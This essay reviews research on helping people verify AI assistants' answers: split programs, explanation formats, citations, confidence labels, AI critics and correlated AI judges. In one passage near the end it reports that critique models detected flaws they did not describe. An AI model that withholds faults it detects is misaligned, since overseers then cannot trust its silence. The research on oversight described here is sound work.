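1. People repaired programs that models had split in different ways, and wrote down how the split had helped or hindered them. The researchers selected five pairs in which one split had worked much better and the comments explained why.
2. For a new program, GPT-4 made an ordinary split. Using the five pairs as examples, it then predicted how a person would criticise that split.
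3. It rewrote the split to meet the criticism, producing several versions.
4. It compared the versions and chose the one that it predicted would have the highest assistive value.

The researchers also checked that the split program gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, because the model might have changed the program while splitting it. People would then have been repairing a different answer.

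Thirty programmers took part. The 11 experts could solve hard problems on a popular practice site, and six of them had won medals in national or international competitions. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones.

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Programs fully repaired, original version | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Programs fully repaired, split version | 63.3% | 90% |
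| Increase in speed | 3.3 times | 2.4 times |

With the split programs, non-experts repaired slightly more than experts did without them. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the programs to pass an average of 68% of their tests. Splitting hardly helped with programs that were already quick to repair, much as the highlighted path in the maze experiments made a clear difference only in the hardest mazes.

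One comparison method turned every loop and every "if" into a separate function. This produced the most and the simplest pieces, but helped people little. The more useful splits followed the logic of the problem. In one program, two functions handled two special cases, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. In another, about opening and closing doors, a separate function for a single door made it obvious that the program treated each door independently, although the doors in the actual problem affected one another. That error resembles the one about the lamp, since both answers rest on an unstated assumption that something has no influence.

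Wen and colleagues showed programmers two ways of splitting an answer into steps and asked which would make repair easier. The majority choice was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time when it had examples from real repairs.

The results apply to a fairly narrow situation. Every program in the main experiment was wrong, so the experiment does not show whether splitting also leads people to reject correct programs. Even the non-experts were capable programmers. Wen and colleagues also did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and the models they used are now old.

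### Making the faulty step easier to find

How an assistant displays its steps also matters. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 students explanations of school maths problems and planted an error in most of the explanations. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The correct steps convert this to 5 feet by 10 feet, or 50 square feet. A faulty explanation might count 200 tiles and give each an area of half a square foot instead of a quarter.

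Each student saw one of four formats. The first was ordinary text that already went step by step, so the experiment compared ways of presenting steps and did not test whether to include them. The interactive text highlighted important numbers and showed one step at a time. The code-like version gave each step as a line that calculated a new value, and the graph drew the quantities as boxes joined by arrows. The last three formats also kept the problem and a short summary next to the explanation, and gave each quantity its own colour.

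| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, but did not differ significantly from one another on verdicts. The differences in time were not significant in direct comparisons. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for verdicts, located steps and times, which looks like a copying error, though they also tested the formats against each other separately.

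The verdicts are less informative than they appear because nine of the ten explanations each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Locating the faulty step is a better measure, because a student can't do that just by being suspicious. But each student saw only one correct explanation, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often each format led people to reject right answers.

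It also can't show which feature made the difference, because the interactive formats changed several things at once. The students already knew the maths, so they had the knowledge to judge every step. A graph of the lamp answer would help the owner see how the two averages lead to 15%, but it would help them find the error only if it had a box for "nothing else changed".

### Why steps did less for marketing staff

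The marketing and sales professionals surveyed by Virk and Liu missed serious flaws, despite warnings and a bonus meant to encourage them to find flaws. When the AI looked for the best marketing strategy, for example, it considered only levels of spending the company had tried before. All ten participants overlooked this, although it takes no technical knowledge to ask whether the company could spend more on advertising. Some also objected to things that were right. One thought the AI should use more data for testing its model than for building it, the reverse of the usual practice.

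Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because the decisions were buried in long paragraphs, or because people could not think of alternatives. In a second survey, they gave 18 new participants analyses laid out in clear steps. For each participant, half of the analyses also listed two alternatives for every step, such as a different way to measure a forecast's error.

The clear steps made people much more likely to notice only one flaw. The task was to find out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this with clear steps, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary text in the first survey. When the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine noticed. The groups are tiny, so even if the layout had no effect, a gap at least as large as that between eight of nine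 and five of ten would occur about one time in seven.

The technical alternatives had mixed results on the other tasks. People who saw them found more flaws on four of the eight tasks and fewer on three. Where the alternatives helped, the flaws people found were not directly related to them, so the extra text may just have made readers think harder. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical or too focused on method. Even when an alternative identified a weakness in the analysis, it often made little difference.

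Several differences probably explain why steps helped the programmers so much more than the marketing staff, though no study has given both groups the same kind of task. The most important may be that the programmers could run the code. They could try a suspicious function on its own, change it and see at once whether the program passed more tests. The marketing staff could only read the steps, so they had no way to find out whether their suspicions were right.

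The programmers also knew what each piece was supposed to do. Anyone who programs can easily judge a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The marketing staff knew about prices and customers, but the steps were about splitting data and comparing models. Virk and Liu think people struggled to apply what they knew in this unfamiliar technical setting. The one flaw that clear steps exposed supports this, because anyone can see that $1,000 is not the whole range from $800 to $1,200.

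The studies also differed in how they split answers. Wen and colleagues selected their splits using evidence from real repairs, while Virk and Liu had a model rearrange each answer and then edited the result by hand. The programmers earned $30 an hour and worked on one program at a time. The marketing staff received $8, with a possible bonus of $6, for judging eight analyses, and some of them showed little interest in the details of the method.

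For someone like the shop owner, an assistant should turn the technical steps into questions about the business. It could list the three weeks with the highest sales and ask what happened in each, instead of explaining how it measured the link between advertising and sales. Similarly, many of Virk and Liu's participants preferred graphs and concrete results to descriptions of statistical methods.

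### Finding steps that are missing

Many of the flaws that the marketing staff missed were omissions, which they noticed less often than faulty logic. For instance, nobody in the first survey named the additional factors that the AI should have considered when predicting sales. Splitting an answer into steps does not solve this, because checking the steps shown does not reveal a missing one.

A tidy list can make omissions harder to notice. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with a *fault tree*, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The diagram had six branches for reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated what share of failures each branch caused.

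Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "other". A second group saw a version that left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Going by the first group's estimates, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Instead, the students attributed more of the failures to the causes still shown. Car mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly.

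Splitting can also distort people's judgement of how important a cause is. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) report in *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* that a cause seemed more important when a diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. If an assistant listed "the lower price attracted new customers" and "the lower price made regular customers buy more" next to "holidays", the owner might give the price cut too much credit.

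Asking another AI whether anything is missing is unreliable. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often an AI judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when something was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the request did not make the judges useful for finding omissions.

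Changing the task helped more. The AI first listed the facts that the transcript established, then checked whether each one was in the note. The more sensitive of two methods that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete ones. That detection rate is still poor, but a checker has something specific to look for when the question is "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" rather than "Is anything missing?"

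People may be better than these AI judges at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checking notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The programmers who spotted the missing special case also show that a list can help someone who knows what should be on it see what is missing.

An assistant could use the same approach for the lamp. Before answering, it could ask the owner what else happened in weeks 14 to 26, and then ask about particular causes, such as holidays, advertising, a competitor's prices or the shop running out of stock. Asking in this order keeps the assistant's suggestions from limiting what the owner thinks of. No list of causes will be complete, so the assistant should also show the owner the two weeks with 400 sales and ask what was different about them.

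## Giving sources the user will open and can judge

The shop owner can check the claim about the lamp against their own sales records and memory. Someone who asks about a drug, a law or a scientific finding usually has neither and must rely on what other people have written, which an assistant normally cites. A citation lets the user check the claim only if the source exists, supports the claim, and is one they can judge.

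| Question | How a citation can fail | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link is dead, or the AI invented the article | A program that opens the link and compares the title |
| Does it support the claim? | The article is real but says something weaker or different | Anyone who finds the relevant passage and understands it |
| Can this user judge it? | The passage supports the claim, but the user can't follow it or doesn't know whether to trust the publisher | Only this user, sometimes with help |

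A source can do well on one quality and badly on another. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) scored 1,517 references, collected from nine AI systems in July 2025, from 1 to 4 on several qualities. Qwen's references came second for authority (3.22) but last for relevance (2.03) and accuracy (2.27). Mistral's came second for relevance (3.48) but last for authority (2.36).

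The scoring method may explain part of Qwen's result. The researchers automatically gave invented or unreachable references the lowest score for accuracy and relevance, but still judged their authority from whatever details the system gave. An invented article in a famous journal could therefore score well on authority, and it would also look good to a user who reads the citation without clicking on it.

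An assistant can check that its sources exist by opening every link before it shows the answer. This would prevent what happened to one chatbot user interviewed by Warren and colleagues, who had followed links to websites that did not exist. Whether a source supports a claim is harder to check automatically. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI judge of whether sources supported claims agreed exactly with human annotators 81% of the time. That is good enough to compare systems, but it would often mislead a user who relied on it for a single claim.

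### How often people open sources

Ouyang and Narechania also asked 12 undergraduates to use the nine systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references on every system. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor.

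Twelve students are too few to compare nine systems. A student who already knew why leaves change colour also had no need to open a source. But the task was to judge accuracy, so these students had more reason to open the sources than most people do.

Larger studies found much the same. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 189 of 308 people never clicked on a source in the four tasks that offered them, and 45 clicked on at least one in all four. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 38 of 57 people opened no links. One of them said the whole point of a chatbot was to get information in one place.

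Sources can affect how people judge an answer even if they never open them. Another participant in the study by Degachi and colleagues was satisfied because the chatbot had supplied links, but admitted to not checking them. Some participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues treated an answer without links as a warning sign. An assistant that attaches three links to every answer may therefore gain users' trust even if nobody checks the links.

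### What sources do to people's judgement

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three links or both.

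| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a check should do. Adding an explanation to the sources seems to have undone most of the benefit when the AI was wrong. Even the best average was barely better than chance, partly because the questions were so misleading.

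Sources also made people more confident when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two thirds of them still gave the wrong answer.

When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them and 19.5% for those who had none. They also took about twice as long (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Participants chose whether to click, so careful people may simply have clicked more. Even those who clicked were usually wrong when the AI was wrong. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but nothing showed readers where on the page to look.

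Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that people could have noticed without an outside source. For the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, claiming that Brazil has two thirds of the continent's population, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The three questions may have differed from the others in other ways, but most people missed the contradictions. More of them might have noticed if the assistant had written 213 ÷ 430 = 0.50 next to the two thirds it claimed.

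### Articles, passages and explanations

An assistant can quote the relevant passage so that people don't have to search the source for it. In an experiment, Irons and colleagues compared this with giving people the full article or an AI-written explanation. Passages and explanations both saved time, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups (85.7% with the article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations).

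Overall accuracy hides an important difference, because 70% of the facts were right and a person could score well by accepting nearly everything. The published averages make it possible to estimate the two kinds of mistake separately. If *a* is the share of right facts that people accepted and *m* the share of wrong ones, then

*acceptance* = 0.7*a* + 0.3*m*

*accuracy* = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *m*)

Solving these for each group gives approximately:

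| What people saw | Right facts rejected | Wrong facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 9% | 26% |
| Three passages | 16% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 2% | 60% |

People with explanations missed more than half of the errors. Those with passages caught the most errors but also rejected the most correct facts. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, passages were about as good as the full article, and explanations were much worse than either.

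But the explanations were at an unfair disadvantage. The researchers had asked a model to justify each extracted fact, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the fact was correct. Some explanations still included objections to a wrong fact. An explanation that gave the case for and against might mislead fewer people. Participants trusted the explanations no more than the articles or passages, but with explanations they placed more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the article and 4.3 with passages).

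Passages have limits too. The system chose the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the AI's answer, so a wrong answer could lead it to the wrong paragraphs. For short facts, such as where a study took place, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, the article group did best, although its lead over the passage group could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). A user can confirm from a passage that climate change threatens a bird, but not that the list of threats is complete. Each passage should therefore link to its place in the full article.

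### Which passage comes first

A long article or several sources may contain dozens of relevant sentences. Showing only a few may leave out one the user needs, but reading all of them takes too long. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) propose keeping every sentence available but putting them in the most useful order. The user reads from the top and stops once they reach a verdict.

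Their example is the claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. One sentence says that the album is by Forevermore, and another says that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. It takes both to refute the claim. A third sentence that only repeats who made the album would add nothing, so it should rank lower, however relevant it looks.

Alt and colleagues score a ranking by

1 / (*r* − *r*\* + 1)

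where *r* is the number of sentences a person has to read before they have enough evidence, and *r*\* is the smallest number that could be enough. In the example, *r*\* is 2. If the two necessary sentences come first and third, *r* is 3 and the score is 1/2. A perfect ranking scores 1.

Rankings were better when the model chose one sentence at a time, taking into account the ones it had already chosen. GPT-4o scored 0.75 this way, compared with 0.69 when it ranked everything at once. It scored 0.94 when one sentence was enough, but only 0.51 when a claim needed three or more. These are old models, and on half of the same data the newer o3 scored 0.88, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o.

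Five computer science students then checked 100 claims, using either the ranked list or a fixed set of sentences that a model had selected.

| | Ranked list | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

The shortest sufficient evidence averaged 1.88 sentences, so students using the ranked list read little more than they had to. Nearly all of the gain in correct verdicts came from claims that people could not otherwise decide. Students with the ranked list could keep reading, but those with the fixed selection could not ask for another sentence, so access to more evidence may have mattered as much as the order. Comparing the ranked list with the same sentences in their original order would show how much the order contributed.

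The researchers had also left out claims that the evidence could not settle, so every claim had enough evidence somewhere in the list. In ordinary use, an AI may make a claim that none of its sources supports. The user would then read through a well-ordered list and find nothing. An assistant should say at the top when it has found no passage that settles the claim.

### How much text to cite

Wang and colleagues found that asking a model to cite single sentences can make its citations worse, even though one sentence is quick for the user to check. In one example, a model correctly answers a question about a man called Alberic III. One sentence of the source names him, and the sentences after it give the family relationship that the question is about. When the model has to choose a single sentence, it cites the one with his name, which doesn't support the answer. When it can cite the whole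 paragraph, the citation includes both the name and the relationship.

The experiment used four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues divided each document into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models cited blocks as they answered. Larger blocks naturally contain more text, so the researchers compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. They scored each citation by

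*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of cited blocks that contain relevant information. *R* is 1 if the cited text as a whole fully supports the statement, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not.

Blocks of four or eight sentences scored highest in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and larger blocks scored highest in the other four. The best size scored 2% to 97% higher than the smallest size compared, with a median of 40%. The answers were about as accurate either way.

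Part of the improvement may come from how the score counts blocks. Suppose a model cites four sentences, one of which fully supports the statement while the others are irrelevant. If the sentences count as four separate blocks, *P* is 1/4, *R* is 1 and *F* is 0.4. If they count as a single block, *P* and *F* are both 1, although the reader gets the same text. *R* is unaffected because it is calculated from all the cited text together. The study also measured only what the models cited, not whether people could check it more easily.

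A reasonable design is to let the model cite a paragraph and highlight its most important sentence. The reader can check that sentence quickly and read the surrounding text to find what "he" or "this effect" refers to. People seem to want something like this, since those interviewed by Warren and colleagues preferred short excerpts that showed which part of a source the AI had used.

### Evidence on both sides

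A quotation may be accurate and still misleading if other sources disagree with it. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a tool that shows this disagreement and lets the reader examine it a little at a time. It works with answers about scientific research:

1. The reader clicks on a sentence in the answer, and the tool splits it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it counts the excerpts that support or contradict it, drawing on all the sources in the answer.
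3. The reader opens a group of excerpts and skims them.
4. A button opens the original paper at the excerpt, with a short explanation of how it bears on the claim.
5. If the excerpt only reports what another study found, the reader can expand it to see excerpts from that study.

The last step deals with a common weakness of citations, which is that the cited source may only repeat a claim from elsewhere. For example, a paper's introduction may say that working with AI makes people's ideas less diverse, and cite another paper for it. An assistant that cites the first paper gives the user a real source that states the claim, but the evidence is in the second paper.

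Fifteen doctoral, medical and master's students each examined one claim with this tool and another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. They had ten minutes for each claim and then, without looking at the sources, rewrote it to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 out of 5 with the new tool and 2.87 with the chatbot. For factual correctness, the averages were 4.13 and 3.07.

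The participants opened a median of 20 excerpts in the original papers, far more than in the studies of ordinary chatbot use. But their task was to review the evidence, and nearly all of them had read more than 20 academic papers before. One participant said that with the chatbot, they had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves. Six of the eight rewritten claims that included evidence on both sides came from people using the new tool.

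Kambhamettu and colleagues tested all the features together, so it's unclear which ones helped. The prototype is also too slow for everyday use, and the team had to find some of the papers by hand. The prototype's counts depend on which sources the AI chose. If an answer cites five papers that agree and leaves out three that don't, the prototype will show unanimous support. To avoid this, the AI would have to search specifically for opposing evidence.

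Most people who ask a chatbot a question will not open 20 excerpts. A line such as "four of these sources support this and two disagree" would give them part of the benefit of reading the excerpts, and might make some curious enough to open one.

### Labels that tell people how far to trust an answer

An assistant could also add a *factuality indicator*, a small signal of how reliable an answer is, such as "high confidence" or a row of source icons. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one conversation and asked them to rate it. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day.

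Participants saw either no indicator or one of five kinds: a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording such as "plant experts agree". After correction for the number of comparisons, people's ratings of the answers' accuracy did not differ significantly between any two of these six conditions. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer affected their trust.

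The level of confidence shown did have a slight effect. People who saw an indicator rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the displayed confidence affected their judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence regardless of correctness, so the indicator gave no information about whether an answer was right. A confidence indicator can only be as useful as the estimate it is based on.

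People also disagree about what such an indicator means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was right. One thought it described how closely the answer followed its source. Another assumed that an AI with high confidence had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

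An assistant can avoid some of this confusion by saying what its confidence is based on. "Three of the four guidelines I opened give this dose" is more useful than "85%", because the user can open the guidelines and check. It also draws attention to the one that differs.

These results come from ratings of screenshots, so they do not show whether an indicator would lead anyone to open a source or act differently. People with a real decision to make might pay more attention. They might also react more strongly to mistakes, since trust fell further when an answer with a high-confidence indicator turned out to be wrong.

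### When the same wording affects people differently

An answer's style may influence whether people check it, and the effect may differ from person to person. Degachi and colleagues made two versions of a chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health, one formal and full of statistics, the other warm, with jokes and emojis. Both gave the same facts, including one error in three replies. Every reply linked to two pages with the correct information, one in the style of a scientific journal and the other in the style of a popular magazine.

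The researchers also measured *health literacy*, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy checked sources more often in the friendly version, while those with low health literacy checked them more often in the formal one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the formal replies may have seemed authoritative to people with high health literacy but hard to understand to those with low health literacy. If so, people with low health literacy may have opened the links more to make sense of the answer than to test it.

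The evidence for this pattern is weak. Only 17 people had low health literacy, split between the two versions. Four participants loaded source pages more than 20 times each, while most loaded none. The statistical model assumes that, after accounting for differences between people, the variance of these counts is roughly equal to their average. The average was 3.6 and the variance about 58, so the results probably look more certain than they are. The chatbot's style also had no significant effect on how often people agreed with it or answered correctly.

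Degachi and colleagues propose varying tone with the system's confidence, for instance by replying more warmly to people with low health literacy when confidence is high. This seems risky because a warm reply would discourage people from checking when the system is confident but wrong, which is when they most need to check. Making an answer harder to read is also an unkind way to get people to open a link. Plain wording with a source at the same reading level would be a better start.

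People can still misjudge a claim when the source is clear. One participant read in the chatbot's answer that more than 600 mg of caffeine a day raises the risk of heart disease, and decided that 500 mg must too because it was close. The chatbot's figure was wrong, so the participant reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When an answer gives a limit, the assistant should say whether the user's own number is above or below it.

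### One dose, two readers

Suppose a doctor and a patient both ask about the dose of labetalol, the blood pressure drug in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. The correct answer was that the dose typically starts at 100 mg twice a day and usually settles at 200 to 400 mg twice a day, while the wrong version started at 500 mg twice a day. Both readers should get the same correct doses, but they need different sources to check them.

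| | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Source to open | The official prescribing information | A plain-language page from a health service or medicines regulator, and the pharmacy label |
| Passage to show | The paragraph on dosage, with the starting dose highlighted, and the section on who should not take the drug | The sentence on the usual dose, with a note on where to find the dose on the label |
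| What to compare | The starting dose, the steps for raising it, and this patient's other illnesses and medicines | The amount per tablet, the number of tablets and how often to take them |
| Sign of a problem | The paragraph gives a different starting dose, or this patient has a reason to avoid the drug | The answer, the page and the label don't fit together |

The doctor can judge whether the general claim is right and whether it applies to a particular person, while the patient can confirm only the general claim. If the patient's label lists 300 mg twice a day, this doesn't contradict a starting dose of 100 mg, because doctors often raise the dose later. The assistant should explain this next to the source. Otherwise, the patient may reject a correct answer or, worse, change a correct dose. If something still doesn't fit, the patient should ask a pharmacist or doctor before changing anything.

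The assistant should also put all the numbers in the same units. The correct answer adds that some patients need 1,200 to 2,400 mg per day, so someone who takes 400 mg twice a day has to double that figure to 800 mg before comparing it. A patient in a hurry could easily miss the change from "twice a day" to "per day", and so could a doctor.

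## What to offer when the user cannot check the answer

For some questions, no test, list of steps or source will let the user check the answer. The outcome may lie in the future, the method may be too advanced for them, or they may have to act before they have time to check. For example, if the shop owner asks how many lamps to order for next year and the assistant says 10,400, or 200 a week, nobody can check that forecast yet.

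An assistant can still offer five things, roughly in this order:

| What to offer | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The part of the answer that the user can check | Part of the answer rests on facts within the user's reach | "Outside the holidays, you sold about 200 lamps a week" |
| A plain statement of what they cannot check | The rest of the answer affects the decision | "Whether demand will stay the same is a guess" |
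| A second model's critique | The user could judge an objection but might not think of it | "The forecast assumes that no other lamp shop opens nearby" |
| A qualified person | A mistake would be costly and someone suitable is available in time | "Ask your accountant whether you could afford to be left with half of these" |
| A cautious step that the user can undo | The user has to act before anyone can settle the question | "Order one month's supply first" |

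### Separating what the user can check

The forecast depends on a claim about past sales, which the owner can check, and a claim that demand will stay the same, which they cannot. The assistant should give both claims and say which one the owner can check. Leaving out the forecast would be little help, because the owner still has to order something.

The owner may confirm the 200 lamps a week and feel they have also confirmed the forecast of 10,400. One of the academics in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues made a similar mistake, accepting two quotations without checking them after finding an earlier one in the source. The assistant should therefore add that past sales cannot confirm the forecast.

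The assistant should also explain why the user cannot check something, because the remedy depends on the reason. If nobody can know yet, the user can only limit the damage from a mistake. If a statistician could check the claim in an hour, the user can decide whether that is worth paying for. If time is short, the user may be able to act now and check later. A standard warning that AI can make mistakes provides none of this information, and the word "probably" helps only if it matches how often the assistant is right.

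### What critiques found, and their false alarms

A *critique* points out possible faults in an answer. People may find it easier to judge one specific objection than the whole answer. OpenAI researchers tested this idea in two studies, both now old.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries of long passages. They asked participants to find as many faults in the summaries as they could, and showed some participants eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had included deliberately. Participants found this flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

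The writers of these summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from people who had help and 73% from people who did not, so the share of invalid criticisms hardly changed. But people with help made more criticisms of both kinds. Based on the published averages, they made about 0.39 invalid and 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.23 and 0.62 for people without help.

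McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic based on GPT-4 to find bugs in code. They compared it with human reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The AI also caught more of the bugs people had planted, but it invented more problems than the human reviewers did. Reviewers who started from the AI's draft caught about as many bugs as the AI did and reported fewer invented ones.

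McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In the other 76%, the reported problem was either not real or too minor to matter much. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% as poorly. Part of the gap between 24% and 6% arises because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

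The people in these experiments could check what the critic wrote. The summary judges had the original passage, and the code reviewers could run the program. A user who cannot check an answer may not be able to check an objection to it either.

More recent studies have also mostly shown AI judgements to experts, but they give some idea of what happens when readers are out of their depth:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One accepted three criticisms of the same paper while commenting each time that they were not an expert in the analysis but that the critique seemed reasonable.
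- *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had four people rate a conference paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled their opinions together, though four people are too few to be sure.
- In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct judgements. They revised about as many of their own ratings when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). A layperson would have no expert rating of their own to fall back on.

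An assistant should therefore ask the critic for objections that this user can judge. The owner may know whether another lamp shop is about to open, but couldn't judge an objection to the forecast's error model. The assistant should also let the critic report that it found nothing. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when the summary was perfect. If users always see an objection, they can't treat its presence as a sign that the answer is flawed.

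### When one model vouches for another

A user who can't judge the critique can rely only on the second model's verdict on the answer. This assumes that the second model doesn't share the first model's mistakes and that it reports the faults it detects, but there is evidence against both assumptions.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models that also score text against a list of criteria. One of the cheaper models made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them. On a medical benchmark, the language models repeated 55.8% of another model's wrong verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if the models had erred independently.

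A second model's approval works like a passed test, so the earlier formula applies. For an answer with a 20% chance of being wrong, and a second model that approves every right answer, approval lowers the chance of error to about 6% if the model also approves 27.5% of wrong answers, to 12% if it approves 55.8%, and only to 18% if it approves 87% (73 of 84). These approval rates come from scoring tasks, so they only illustrate how much shared errors matter.

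Adding more models helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the problem in its title. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth only two if *ρ* is about 0.44. "Nine AI models agree" would sound far more convincing to most users than it should.

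A model may also detect a fault without reporting it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could recognize flawed answers with how well they could describe the flaws. The results suggested that the models detected some flaws they did not describe, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. So if a critic raises no objection, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

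An assistant can make the second opinion somewhat more independent by giving the other model the question and the sales records before showing it the first answer. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, a similar precaution helped AI-written tests catch more faults. The assistant should tell the user that the reviewer was another AI. If the two models disagree about something important and the user can't tell which is right, the user needs a person to check the answer.

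### Referring the user to someone qualified

"Consult a professional" is easy to add to any answer and often useless. The user may not know which professional to ask, may not be able to afford one, or may have asked the assistant because they couldn't get an appointment. A referral is worth making when a mistake would have serious consequences and someone with the right knowledge is available in time.

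A good referral also makes the expert's work quicker. It should name the kind of person to ask, the exact question and what to bring. For example, the assistant could write a one-page summary for the owner to take to the accountant, listing the past sales, the assumption about next year and the cost of unsold lamps. The accountant could then check the doubtful part without reading the whole conversation.

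When many people have the same question, one expert can check the answer for all of them. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied this in a first-year economics course at a British university. A lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to produce podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides from the course documents. A teaching assistant the students knew checked everything against those documents and had the AI redo whatever was vague or didn't fit the course. The students received the materials labelled as AI-generated and academically verified.

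The course had two halves, each worth 50 marks in the same exam, and only the second half had these materials. Dang and Nguyen compared how much the marks for each half changed from the previous year, when neither half had the materials. Each year had 85 students.

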